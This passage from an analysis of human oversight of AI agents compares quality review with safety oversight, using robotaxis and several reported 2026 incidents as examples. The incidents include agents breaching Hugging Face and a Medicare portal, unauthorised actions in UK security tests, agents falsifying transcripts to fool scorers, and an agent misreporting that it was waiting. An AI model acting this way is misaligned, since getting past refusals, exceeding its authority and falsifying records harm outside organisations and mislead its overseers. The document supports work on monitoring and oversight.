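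A car's mistakes take effect immediately, so driving has no equivalent of best-of-n or of a review at the end of the job. An engineer can throw away a bad conversion script and ask for another, but a car can't make several attempts at a junction and keep the best one. Although companies can test driving software in simulation, nobody can review a particular turn before the car makes it.

Most office mistakes also lose money or time, not lives. In the worked example, review stopped being worthwhile at a success rate of about 91%, which would be far too low for a car. A company can usually decide for itself to stop reviewing an agent's work, whereas Waymo needs permits to carry passengers in California. Even remote assistance may come under closer control. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked federal safety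 officials to investigate it.

All three differences suggest that human review will end sooner in most office work than it did in driving. The exceptions are jobs where an agent's actions are hard to undo, such as sending payments or deleting records, and regulated work such as medicine. An agent that messages patients directly, for example, is more like a robotaxi than a coding assistant.

Driving has an advantage over office work because cars repeat the same job millions of times, which lets a company build a long track record. Waymo's cars also keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). One-off office jobs leave no such record, so they may need reviewers for longer.

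The change in how people oversee the cars is the part most likely to carry over to AI agents. The number of people per car fell from one or two to a small fraction, and their job changed from watching everything to answering questions. Waymo still uses human help. Programmers who stop approving each of an agent's actions but still read its finished code have taken a similar step. The next step would be to review only the cases an agent refers to them, but agents would have to recognize when they are likely to fail much more reliably than they do now.

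Waymo also removed its safety drivers based on location rather than trip length. A five-mile ride in Phoenix could go without a safety driver while a ride of the same distance in San Francisco still needed one. A firm could phase out review in the same way, starting with the kinds of job its agent has the best record on, even if some of them are long.

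## Does review bought for quality also catch unsafe behaviour?

Reviewers who read only finished work would probably have missed three well-documented cases from 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their authority. Security staff, automated alerts and a later search of old runs revealed those cases. Still, a firm that pays for quality review already has part of what it needs for safety oversight, and the rest may be inexpensive to add.

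### What a firm gets for free

A firm that has people check its agents' work for commercial reasons already has a point at which a person can reject it. It usually also has a record of what the agent delivered and who accepted it. Its staff are used to sending work back and know the job well enough to notice when something is odd. None of this comes out of a safety budget, so the safety check adds only the time a reviewer spends asking how the agent got its result, which might be a minute.

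The jobs that firms review for quality may also be the ones on which agents are most likely to break rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. If agents in ordinary firms behave the same way, they will mostly break rules on jobs they can't do, and a firm that reviews its agents' least reliable work will already have a reviewer on those jobs.

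But the agent that opened non-public files on an Australian government website was working on an ordinary research question about medical spending, so tasks that look easy can also lead an agent to access restrictions.

### Results and actions

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes between completing a task and completing it within the rules. A task is complete if the final state of the world, x_T, meets the goal. To comply with policy, the agent must also have kept every action a_t within the set A of actions it had authority to take, and preserved whatever the task required it to leave intact. Quality review mostly tests the final state. Safety oversight also has to test the actions, so the two can disagree:

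| | Agent stayed within its authority | Agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | both accept | quality review accepts, safety oversight should object |
| Bad result | quality review rejects the work | quality review rejects the work but may never learn of the breach |

One of the paper's examples belongs in the bottom right. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

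Of the run's 98 actions, only renaming the account and sending the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A quality reviewer would have seen that there was no server and rejected the work. She would not have learned from the missing server that an administrator's account now had the wrong name, which the agent never changed back. If the agent had somehow got the code after renaming the account, she might have accepted the work.

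Longer jobs give an agent more chances to exceed its authority, even if the result takes no longer to read. Suppose each action independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding that authority (an invented rate). A run of 98 actions then has a 9% chance of including at least one such action, and a run of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

Some agents also make bad work look right. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) describes deception in about 25 of 44 incidents of misbehaviour. In one case, an agent that had cheated widened a confidence interval to make its answer look plausible. In five incidents, the agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer review. Closer review would presumably have exposed most of the other deceptions, which is some evidence in favour of quality review. But the 44 incidents are only those that somebody found, so the share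 that can survive careful review may be higher.

Approving each action is the common form of commercial oversight that comes closest to what safety requires, because the person sees the action before it happens. Programmers are also giving it up faster than the other common forms.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026?

All three incidents happened while organizations were training or testing models, often with normal safeguards switched off. Nobody was buying the agents' work, so what a quality reviewer would have seen is hypothetical, though there are records of who noticed the incidents.

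| Incident | What the agents had to deliver | Would the result have shown it? | Who found it | Time until the operator knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | answers to security exercises | very unlikely | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security staff | 9 days |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | research on medical spending | only if a reviewer questioned the source | OpenAI, searching old runs | up to 54 days |
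| UK AI Security Institute, 25–28 July | answers to a security challenge | very unlikely | the institute's security team | up to 3 days |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked. A reviewer would have learned almost nothing about this from their submitted answers.

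Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own, without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about activity against OpenAI's internal systems the day before. That activity was separate from the attack, so the discovery was partly luck.

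OpenAI staff had seen warning signs before the attack. By late May, one team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents in the security test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and blocked some routes, then resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

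So more detection alone might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI had an alarm and people to answer it, but those people did not treat what they saw as a reason to stop. The optimistic case for commercial review is strongest here, because reviewers who reject work every day can do so without first deciding that there is an emergency.

The Medicare case is less clear-cut. The agent was trying to answer a question about spending when the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests. It found a way around the refusals. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the government called the impact relatively minor. A reviewer who traced every figure to its source might have noticed one that the public could not look up, but checking only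 that the figures were right would have given no reason to object, because figures from a non-public file can be accurate.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a search of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, but nobody there opened the message for almost 36 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to notice the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An outside victim caught the Hugging Face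 attack, but the Medicare case shows that firms can't rely on victims to detect attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded fastest. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

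Because 8% of the runs had problems, someone who read the full records of 12 runs chosen at random would have had about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the 10 with problems. Reading only the submitted answers from the same 12 runs would probably have revealed nothing.

### Fewer errors, costlier accidents

A firm has a commercial reason to stop reviewing an agent's work once mistakes become rare. But the case for safety oversight depends on how often the agent exceeds its authority and how much harm it can then do. A more capable agent may exceed its authority less often but cause more damage each time.

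Suppose an agent's rate of faulty work falls from 20% to 5%, and its rate of unauthorized acts falls from one job in 1,000 to one in 10,000. If the average unauthorized act now does 50 times as much damage, the expected harm per job rises fivefold. Yet the firm in the worked example has already stopped paying for review at a 95% success rate.

For a job with $100 of labour, reviewing everything at that success rate costs the firm about $11 more than it saves. Preventing harm could justify the extra cost, but only if the reviewer can see the unauthorized acts. If one job in 10,000 includes such an act and she notices half of them, the average harm per act has to exceed about $220,000 for review to be worth its cost. If she reads only results and notices one in 50, it has to exceed about $5.5 million. Both figures assume that the firm would bear the whole loss, but in all three incidents the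 targets were outsiders.

How quickly the harm will grow is uncertain. The Hugging Face attack relied on previously unknown security flaws and on coordination among hundreds of agents, which would have been much harder for weaker models. By contrast, Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", and the attempts during the British tests failed. The harm also depends on what the agent can reach, so giving an agent few permissions limits the damage however capable it is.

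Unauthorized acts may not become rarer on their own either. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the Hugging Face attack, because successful shortcuts sometimes earned a reward. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. But OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software in its commercial coding product can cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to under 1% of the rate in its research set-up. Customers may face a much lower risk than the July tests suggest, though this estimate comes from the company that sells the product.

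### Adding a record of actions

Firms can combine quality review with safety oversight by logging what an agent does, having software monitor the log, and sending suspicious actions to the person who already reviews the work.

The reviewer doesn't need to read everything. For the agent that renamed its account, a list of outside changes would have had two lines, and the first would have shown the problem. Such a list would have been less useful in the Medicare case, where the agent mostly read files. A useful summary would therefore also show which outside systems the agent contacted, which of them refused a request, and whether the agent got in anyway. A person could check that in a minute or two for most jobs.

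Such a record can also improve quality, which gives a firm a commercial reason to pay for it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The typical mistake occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, so a person or program that read the record early could have saved most of the wasted work. A language model annotated the runs, and most of the failures were ordinary errors, so these figures don't show how many unauthorized acts a reader would catch.

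OpenAI makes stronger claims for automated monitoring. It says the action monitor in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested. It also says a second monitor, which reads the models' reasoning as well, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI tested both monitors on an attack it already knew about, and it doesn't report how often they raise false alarms.

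The false-alarm rate matters because unauthorized acts are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of them, wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, and watches an agent that exceeds its authority in one run in 10,000. A person would have to check about 112 alarms to find each real one. Even so, if each alarm takes as long to check as a finished job in the worked example, the checks would cost only 0.2 units per job, against 20 for reviewing every job. The difficulty is that a reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms in a row may stop paying attention and dismiss a real one.

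Reading a random sample of runs would cost about as much but find far less. If one run in 10,000 contains an unauthorized act, a reviewer who reads 1,000 complete records has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. A sample can be used to estimate how often agents break minor rules, but a monitor has to cover every run to catch rare breaches.

An agent may also try to alter the record. Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, but they found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A firm should keep its logs where the agent can't write to them, and compare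 them with the records of the systems the agent contacted.

Since the attack, OpenAI also expects its on-call teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had needed a reason to stop the test. An ordinary firm could also make pausing the default, because stopping one agent's job for half an hour rarely does much harm.

Real-time monitoring also seems to have helped OpenAI tell victims sooner. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but it reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Searching old logs is slower and can be expensive. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to examine about 50 petabytes of data. By then, it had told more than 100 organizations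 about incidents involving its agents.

### What the law requires

Governments can require oversight even when it isn't profitable. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The amount of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

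The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

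This is closer to safety oversight than to quality review, since it covers the system's operation as well as its results. It requires a person to approve every output only in special cases, such as biometric matches, so a firm could otherwise meet it with good monitoring and staff who can intervene. Article 26 of the Act also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The events of 27 June suggest that authority may be the hardest of these to secure in practice, because someone has to be willing to stop work that others want finished.

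The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than tenfold between August 2026 and December 2027.

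Most coding and research agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, so Article 14 will not cover them. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. It would probably not have required human oversight in any of the three incidents, even if they had happened in the EU after the duties took effect.

Australia is considering a different kind of rule, which would make companies report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome one. Such a rule would have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI recording the Medicare breach and reporting it, but not the eight weeks before that, when the company had the logs and had not yet found the breach in them.
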